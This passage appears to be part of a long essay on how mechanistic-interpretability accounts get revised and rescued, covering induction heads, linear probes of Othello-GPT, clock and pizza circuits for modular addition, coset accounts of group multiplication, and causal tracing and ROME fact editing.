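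If strong induction heads were a necessary stage, the altered model should have been worse at few-shot learning. On 34 tasks whose answers the model can't copy from the prompt, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the team excluded prompts that included the right answer among their examples, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%, and it acquired the ability at about the same point in training as the ordinary one. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model and still mattered to its performance.

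The experiment weakened copying without eliminating it, and both models did poorly on many of the tasks, so a few weak induction heads might still help few-shot ability begin to develop. But that ability evidently doesn't require strong induction heads to form suddenly. The experiment also tested the assumption that had linked the two meanings of in-context learning. Over training, the altered model's token-loss difference got worse while its few-shot ability developed normally.

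The function-vector account has also needed revision. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found that, in three models, some of the heads that respond most to the examples in a prompt push the model away from the right answer, much as the negative name movers do in the indirect-object circuit.

### Which revision was better?

The narrower claim about in-context learning is the better revision, mainly because researchers tested it on cases it wasn't based on. If induction heads exist to copy, a model that has another way to copy should develop fewer of them. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component, which had 4 induction heads on one test, while ordinary models had 13 to 15. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports the effect of silencing the 16 strongest induction heads in a Pythia model. Accuracy on combinations that appeared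 in the prompt fell from 66% to 26% in one test and from 81% to 56% in another, while the model's ability to produce new combinations hardly changed.

Redwood's refinements implied new predictions too. If queries and keys use three tokens, for example, an induction head should respond more strongly when two preceding tokens match than when only one does. The team could have measured this directly but reported only the recovered loss, the number it had been trying to raise. Redwood did handle the failure well. It accepted that the account was wrong and tested the queries, keys and values separately to find the weakest part, much as Darden recommends, though its first refinement changed all three.

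The two cases also differ in what the revised account was compared with. Redwood compared each hypothesis only with earlier versions of itself, whereas the claim about in-context learning was narrowed because function-vector heads did better on few-shot tasks in a direct comparison.

The original claim's scope has shrunk more than its reputation. Barez and colleagues say in their November 2026 survey that ablations support a causal role for induction heads in in-context learning in the attention-only model, and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle. This is accurate for copying, but a reader who takes "in-context learning" to mean answering "Oslo" will come away believing a claim that Yin and Steinhardt's ablations contradict.

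## Othello: a failed probe and a successful rescue

The cases so far concerned particular circuits. In 2022, a small transformer trained on Othello produced a result that cast doubt on a more basic assumption behind many of the field's methods.

Two people play Othello on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore affect distant squares, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

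In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Given a list of the squares played so far, such as "F4", it predicted the next one. It never received the board, the rules or the colour of any disc. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

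Li and colleagues proposed that the network keeps track of the board and uses it to find legal moves.

### What the linear hypothesis predicted

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent properties of their input as directions in the space of their internal values. If so, a researcher can measure a property by multiplying each internal value by a fixed weight and adding the results. A linear probe does only this, with weights learned from examples. For Othello, it computes a score for each possible state of a square (black, white or empty) and picks the highest.

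If Othello-GPT tracks the board and the linear representation hypothesis is true, some linear probe should recover the board almost perfectly from the model's activations. A failure would matter beyond Othello because other interpretability methods also rely on linear representations. Researchers can split a linear score into contributions from each component because the residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, and sparse autoencoders assume that properties correspond to directions.

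In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear, from a weak version, that some are. A single clear counterexample refutes the strong version but almost never the weak one.

### The probes disagree

The linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% that Li and colleagues got from an untrained network. A non-linear probe, itself a small two-layer network, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. On the untrained network its error rate was still about 25%, so the probe was not just computing the board from the moves.

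Li and colleagues then tested whether Othello-GPT used what the non-linear probe had found. They adjusted the network's internal values step by step until the probe classified one square as a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

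This was a serious anomaly for the strong hypothesis. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recalls taking the interventions as moderate evidence for a non-linear representation, which would have been bad news for mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah, whose work had helped to popularise the hypothesis, predicted that the probe was doing extra computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was non-linear.

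### Why a probe for "black" had to fail

Nanda found a clue in a single neuron in layer 5. On odd-numbered moves, which Black normally plays, it responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2. On even-numbered moves, which White normally plays, it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one belonging to the player about to move. The network seemed to represent discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

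If the model stores +1 along some direction when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, then a disc that stays black for two moves is stored as +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

| Player to move | Disc on the square | Stored value | Is it black? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | Black | +1 | Yes |
| White | Black | −1 | Yes |
| Black | White | −1 | No |
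| White | White | +1 | No |

A linear probe that reads only the stored value can't answer correctly, because +1 means "yes" in the first row and "no" in the last. Telling the probe whose turn it is doesn't help. Let m be the stored value and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The probe computes

score = a × m + c × t + b

and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The first two rows require a + c + b and −a − c + b to be positive. Adding them gives 2b, so b must be positive. The last two rows require −a + c + b and a − c + b to be negative, and adding those shows that b must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions.

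A non-linear probe can avoid this problem by checking whether m and t have the same sign, and Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do so. This would explain why the original linear probe failed and the non-linear one succeeded.

The linear probe still got most squares right because it could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, and many discs keep the colour they had when placed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on who had placed each disc and how long ago, without simulating captures. The classifier identified black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy. Garg's linear probe of Othello-GPT reached only about 74% with the same labels, so its score was no evidence that the network tracked captures.

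### Testing the new labels

Nanda blamed an auxiliary hypothesis, that the network represents discs as black or white. A sceptic could test this hypothesis without adopting the new labels. On odd-numbered moves, "black" and "mine" normally pick out the same discs, so if Nanda was right, a linear probe restricted to those moves should succeed with the original labels. If the representation were essentially non-linear, this probe should fail too. Nanda found that it was nearly perfect, at least away from the beginnings and ends of games. A second probe, trained on even-numbered moves, learned nearly the opposite directions.

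Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained one probe on all moves with the new labels. The rescue succeeded, although Wattenberg had expected the opposite result.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

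This accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nanda had chosen the labels after seeing how the network behaved. The interventions provided a new test. If the probe had found the directions the network uses, adding the "mine" direction to the network's internal values should make it treat an opponent's disc as belonging to the player to move. The team added the relevant direction at each layer and counted errors as Li and colleagues had. The average was 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the non-linear edits and 2.72 with no edit.

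The team also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which Li and colleagues had not tried. This left 0.02 errors on average, compared with 0.11 for the non-linear method and 2.73 with no edit. These tests could easily have failed, since a direction can correlate with a property without affecting the network's predictions. The team did have to do some tuning, because the edits worked only when they changed enough layers.

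This rescue was legitimate by all the standards discussed earlier. Nanda checked the blamed assumption separately, and the revised account made new predictions that came true, so Lakatos would have called the change progressive. The revised account still covered every square on the board, so the rescue didn't rely on narrowing the hypothesis. It also matched or beat the rival account on the rival's intervention test, using a simpler method.

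Later experiments have supported it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear board representations that generally became stronger with depth, and showed that editing them at certain layers changed the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded from a different kind of probing that all of them had learned the board layout. In 2026 Garg reran the linear probes with the new labels on the original network and got 98.6%.

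In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) extended the test to variants of Othello. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked on all the variants. When a network had learned two games, researchers could use the directions found for one to edit its representation of the board in the other almost as well as with that game's own directions. The relabelling therefore also works under rules it was not devised to explain.

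### How much the rescue supports the general hypothesis

This kind of repair is risky because, if researchers can rename a property whenever a linear probe fails, no failure will ever count against the hypothesis. An unrestricted non-linear mapping creates a similar problem, since it can make almost any account fit. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with an example from physics. A neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects represents the squared distance linearly but the distance itself non-linearly. Newton's law of gravitation uses the squared distance, so it isn't obvious which of the two is the natural label.

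Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves in Othello unchanged, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, not black from white. Someone could have worked this out from the rules before looking inside the network. Most properties of language have no comparable rules to reason from, which is why Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the data and the definition of the property in advance.

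Evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis has since grown. Lee and colleagues list several apparent counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though many properties are roughly linear. Some of its defenders are trying to rescue it again. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles can arise when a network compresses correlated linear features into a small space, but also finds features that may be real exceptions. The Othello result removed one important counterexample, but it can't settle whether the hypothesis holds for language models.

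### A board built from local rules

If Othello-GPT finds its moves by first working out the board, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this prediction was partly wrong. For each position, they recorded the earliest layer at which their probes had every square right and the earliest at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first, even when the team required only the squares that made those moves legal to be right.

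Editing the network's board representation late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for no edit. The network therefore uses this representation in the endgame, but apparently doesn't rely on it alone. Nanda and colleagues hypothesized that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, including simpler ones that suffice when few squares are empty.

How the network works out the board is a separate question. A person would update the board after every move, but a transformer can't do this for a whole game, because it would need about as many layers as there are moves. Later work found neurons that follow rules tied to particular squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one that implements this rule:

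If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 may well have trapped a line running to D4, but it can be wrong if the move captured discs only along a diagonal. On the local-rules account, the network combines many such rules, some of which correct the mistakes of others, instead of using a single procedure for the whole board.

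Singh and colleagues tested how much of the network short rules could describe. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict its activity. Trees at most four questions deep described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. Replacing well-described neurons with their trees reduced the network's accuracy only slightly, while removing those neurons reduced it a lot.

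The team also ablated neurons that, according to their trees, responded to one particular pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the central squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when the same move was legal because of a different pattern. The rules therefore predict which moves the ablation will affect, but in most cases something else kept the probability from falling that far. One candidate is a set of circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move. Singh and colleagues attribute these circuits to Maar, who wrote *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, and do not regard them as rule-based.

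### What "world model" can mean

Researchers often say that Othello-GPT has a world model. Chawla and colleagues use the term to mean an internal representation from which someone can reconstruct the state of the game. Othello-GPT has such a representation, and a collection of local rules can produce one.

There is much weaker evidence that the network has learned the rules of Othello in a general form and will apply them reliably to any sequence of moves and any new task, which many readers may take the phrase to imply. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained Othello models further on small new tasks and checked whether what they learned carried over between move sequences that lead to the same board. The models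 played legal moves nearly 100% of the time, but made poor use of the board on the new tasks.

A network's behaviour also depends on its training data. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues report later tests in which a championship-trained network can predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. It also produces mostly invalid games when researchers replace a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Knowing only that a network "has a world model" would therefore not be enough to predict which behaviour it will show.

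## Group arithmetic: rival accounts of the same networks

Because nobody can test Othello-GPT on every possible game, some researchers study networks on tasks small enough to try every input. A favourite is addition modulo p, where you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p. Clock time works this way with p = 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Even on these tasks, researchers have published conflicting accounts of nearly identical networks, each with tests that seemed to confirm it.

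### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, and the team wanted to know what the network had learned.

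Their account is that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. It stores each input a as the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle.
2. It combines the two inputs into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a+b)/p. This uses school identities such as cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so the network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other.
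3. It gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), and adds up the scores for several values of k.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which always happens when c is the right answer. For example, if p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the right answer is c = 1.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
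| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38. Adding a second raises the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. For p = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015, and the network used five frequencies.

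Few accounts of a language model have evidence as good as this one. The formula with those five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the team replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3%.

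### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and asked whether similar networks always use it. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention gives both inputs the same fixed weight, which removes a convenient way to multiply them together.

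They concluded that the constant-attention network used a different procedure, which they called the pizza. It places the numbers on a circle as before, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which MLP layers compute easily. The two procedures give slightly different scores:

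clock score = cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

pizza score = |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Four pairs that all sum to 1 modulo 7 show its effect when k = 1.

| Pair | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

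The pizza algorithm works badly when the inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks get round this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

The team used the extra factor to tell the procedures apart. Their first measure, distance irrelevance, is how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of its overall variation. A low value suggests the pizza procedure, because the logit then depends mostly on a − b. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. The second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input's vector. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so the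 pizza procedure should score close to 100%, while multiplication generally breaks the symmetry. The constant-attention network scored 99.4% and the ordinary one 33.4%.

Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, but the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock account might have taken 75% as fairly good support for it.

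These results narrowed the claim that networks add by rotating a clock hand. Anyone who had extended it to constant-attention networks would have wrongly predicted that the right answer's logit does not depend on a − b. The narrower claim also included a condition that others could test. When the team varied attention strength between the two extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. But only 34% of the team's one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did, so most of the networks they trained may use neither procedure in its pure form.

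### One procedure after all?

Two papers from 2025 tried to reunite the accounts. In the first, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) began with the failed prediction that networks would use the Chinese Remainder Theorem when p is not prime. The theorem replaces one large remainder problem with several small ones. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A network using this method should learn frequencies that match the factors of p. The networks did tend to learn such frequencies, but often learned only one of them, alongside others that matched no factor. The neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike.

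The team therefore loosened the account so that each neuron narrows the answer to a range of neighbouring candidates on some circle, and several circles together single out the right one. This was a good repair by Lakatos's standard, because the revised account predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of p, and counts across a wide range of moduli followed that curve closely.

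McCracken and colleagues describe their unifying account as a template that clock and pizza circuits could each fit, so it doesn't settle which of them a given network uses. Part of the account is also hard to refute, because a neuron whose activity follows a wave around the circle will be active over some range of neighbours however the network uses that activity.

Several of the same researchers then made the bolder claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined together all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In a clock, the inputs to these neurons should form a circle with one position for each sum. In both networks, the inputs formed a filled disc, as the pizza account predicts, and two dimensions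 captured over 99% of the variation.

This is a serious problem for the clock account of the ordinary-attention network, but it doesn't mean the two networks are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds more of each kind and compared them using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. They used a simpler network that receives the two inputs side by side as a baseline.

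| What they compared | Distance between constant- and ordinary-attention networks | Distance from either to the simpler network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where neurons respond most strongly | 0.03 | 0.17 or more |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.24 or more |

Both differences between the attention networks were statistically significant, and the second was large. The team also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond partly to the sum a + b, as a clock would require. The evidence is stronger for a shared first step than for a single procedure. Three years after *Progress measures*, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still took as its first question how a trained network uses its circular features to add precisely.

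### Shuffling five objects

Addition modulo p is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. A network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric account to groups in general. They used representation theory, which assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations, and the scores are the cosines above. For shuffles of five objects, the "standard" representation assigns each shuffle a 4-by-4 matrix. A simpler one assigns each shuffle a single number,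 +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does.

On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate c by adding up the diagonal entries of the matrix for doing the combined shuffle and then undoing c. This sum, called the trace, is largest when undoing c returns every object to where it started, which means that c is the right answer.

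The predicted scores for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and a network that used only those scores had 70% lower loss. Removing the product of the 4-by-4 matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Chughtai and colleagues found broadly similar results for seven groups.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with the same design on the same task but reached a different conclusion. In their account, the networks check simple statements about the combined shuffle, such as "the object in place 1 ends up in place 5", rather than multiplying 4-by-4 matrices. Each neuron helps to check one such statement. The shuffles that make such a statement true form what mathematicians call a coset.

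A neuron can check this statement with one addition. The first shuffle moves the object in place 1 to an intermediate place, and the second fills place 5 from an intermediate place. The statement is true only if these two intermediate places are the same. The network can assign the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, then add the first intermediate place's number to the negative of the second's. The total is zero exactly when the places match. If the neuron is active, the statement is false, and the network favours candidates for which it is also false. There are 25 statements of this form, and together they identify every shuffle.

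These neurons output zero whenever their total is negative, so an output of zero could mean either a match or a negative total. Distinguishing the two requires more neurons with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues realized that replacing this rule with the absolute value should therefore help. When they did, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. In another test, they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, and accuracy fell to zero. It recovered completely when they reversed the signs of both inputs' contributions.

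### How both accounts could pass

Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the one-number representation, where it amounts to multiplying +1s and −1s. They agreed that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence was sound. That evidence also fitted the coset account because, as they proved, the number of cosets two shuffles share is correlated with the trace.

For the standard representation and the 25 statements about places, the trace is exactly one less than the number of shared cosets, which is the number of objects that the candidate and the right answer put in the same place.

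| Candidate | Score from shared cosets | Score from the matrix trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | 5 | 4 |
| Differs from it by one swap | 3 | 2 |
| Puts every object in a different place | 0 | −1 |

Subtracting 1 from every logit does not change the network's probabilities, so a network that counts matching places will produce the scores that the matrix account predicts. No test of the logits alone can distinguish the two accounts. Chughtai and colleagues' tests could easily have refuted the idea that the network had merely memorised its training examples, but they were not severe tests, in Mayo's sense, against the counting account, which nobody had yet proposed.

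The coset account had a similar weakness. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions' success was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although their failure could have counted heavily against it.

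Wu and colleagues proposed a fuller account that keeps the main observations of both. It starts from a small set of points that the matrices only rearrange. For four objects, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five objects, they are evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one per object. In a complete circuit, the network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points. The matrices explain the patterns that Chughtai and colleagues saw. The cosets appear because a neuron's response to an input shuffle depends only on where the shuffle sends one of the points. The account also specifies how the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights fit together, which the earlier accounts did not.

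The new account also explained why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4-by-4 matrices, a pattern Chughtai and colleagues had noticed but could not explain. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit for the standard representation needs 25 neurons because its smallest set of points has five members, while the other needs 100 because its smallest set has ten.

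### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network. Anyone can find the exact accuracy by running the network on all 14,400 pairs. That requires no understanding, but a good explanation should make the work shorter. Their program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
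2. It finds how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. In the fuller account, this lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
3. It calculates a limit on how much of that lead the differences between the real and idealised networks could remove.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is greater than the limit. The real network must get all of these right.

Suppose the idealised network's right answer leads by 10. If the real network can reduce this lead by at most 7, the program has proved that the real network's answer is right. If the limit is 12, the program hasn't proved this, although the real network may still be right. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the real weights instead of assuming the explanation is true.

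The team trained 100 networks on the five-object task.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The fuller account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The coset account | 0% | Not reported here, since the bound is empty |

With the fuller account, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and almost nothing for about half. It guaranteed nothing for any network with the coset account. The matrix account doesn't explain how the hidden neurons carry out the multiplication, and Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from either earlier account.

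When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks where the fuller account failed, they found that many departed from it in definite ways, such as missing pairs of points. Excluding these networks left 55 of the 100, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. The account therefore describes only about half of the networks, although all 100 show the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported. Without the proofs, Wu and colleagues might well have claimed to understand them all.

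A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against an account than a high guarantee is in its favour, because the result also depends on how someone translates the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they translated the coset account. That account was incomplete, but much of its description of individual neurons remains in the account that replaced it.

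### Why a rival could win, and how far proofs can go

Replacing an account was easier here than in the earlier cases. Each team could train networks of the same design as its rivals' and compare accounts over every possible input instead of a sample of sentences. Mathematicians had already worked out the structure of the task, so researchers had precise alternatives to draw on. Researchers could then use the proofs to compare the accounts on a common scale that none of the earlier teams had chosen to suit its own explanation.

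Most of these advantages disappear in a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so a proof about all of them would need an explanation that covers huge numbers of prompts at once. The group's symmetry provides this in the shuffling task, but ordinary language has no known symmetry of that kind. For most prompts, nobody has defined a single right answer for a proof to check either.

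The explanation must also match the real network closely, because anything it leaves out widens the limit in step 3. The limit was already too wide for about half of these networks, which have only one hidden layer. The saving was only about a factor of three, although in theory it grows with the size of the group. Wu and colleagues cite two related efforts, also on toy tasks. Jason Gross and colleagues proved guarantees for networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and Chun Hei Yip and colleagues did so for networks that do modular addition.

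## Stored facts: locating a fact did not show where to edit it

Researchers can't exhaustively prove an account of how a language model stores facts about the world, but they can test it by editing the network. If they know where a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, they should be able to change "Seattle" to "Paris" there. In 2022 a team made edits like this and presented their success as confirmation of its account. A year later, other researchers found that the same edits also work in layers where, according to the team's own method, the fact is not stored.

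### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal values.
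2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved value, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that value carries information the answer depends on.

They repeated the third run for every layer and token. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single value at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring values at the end of the prompt in the last layers also helped a lot, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there, but the effect at the name was new. Restoring MLP outputs at the name's last token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention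 outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts. When the model reaches the end of a subject's name, these layers add what they have stored about the subject, and attention heads later copy that information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store a given fact equally well.

### The edit offered as confirmation

To test the account, the team designed an edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key, the pattern of neuron activity for a subject, into a value, the layer's output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers:

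1. average the neuron activity at the end of "Space Needle" over many short texts, which gives the key k;
2. search for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it completes "Space Needle is a";
3. change the matrix so that k produces v.

The change affects every other key q as well:

new output for q = old output for q + overlap(q, k) × (v − old output for k)

The overlap is 1 for the Space Needle's own key. If another landmark's key has an overlap of 0.1, its output gets a tenth of the same change. ROME calculates the overlap in a way that keeps the change small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

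The team tested ROME on CounterFact, its own collection of false statements to insert. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one almost every time, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%.

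Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It carried over to paraphrases best when they made it at the last token of the name and in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This matched the tracing results, and they took the match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

This reasoning implies that edits should work best where tracing locates the fact. The team had checked this prediction only on averages over many facts, and those averages could match even if tracing were no help in choosing where to edit any particular fact.

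### Fact by fact, the link disappears

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison separately for each fact, taking two measurements at several layers. It used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly.

The tracing effect was the fraction of the lost probability that they recovered by restoring the MLP outputs around that layer. In one of their examples, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5. The rewrite score was the rise in the false answer's probability after a ROME edit, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

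If the prediction were right, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer would be easier to edit there. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages need care because nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation must come from failures at the last layer. But the high scores are a problem for the account, because edits worked even for the many facts that tracing placed in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that researchers normally edit. The result also held for paraphrases,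 similar subjects, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

The conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact is a partial defence, since it gives no reason to expect edits to work better in one middle layer than in another. But it doesn't explain why edits also work near the beginning and end of the network.

### Trying to restore the link

Hase and colleagues considered whether they had chosen the wrong kind of edit, because ROME inserts a false answer, while tracing restores a true one from a corrupted prompt. They tried four other editing problems, some much closer to tracing. They used the example prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

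| Editing problem | Goal of the edit |
| --- | --- |
| Error injection (the original) | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the name was corrupted |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable even when the name is corrupted |

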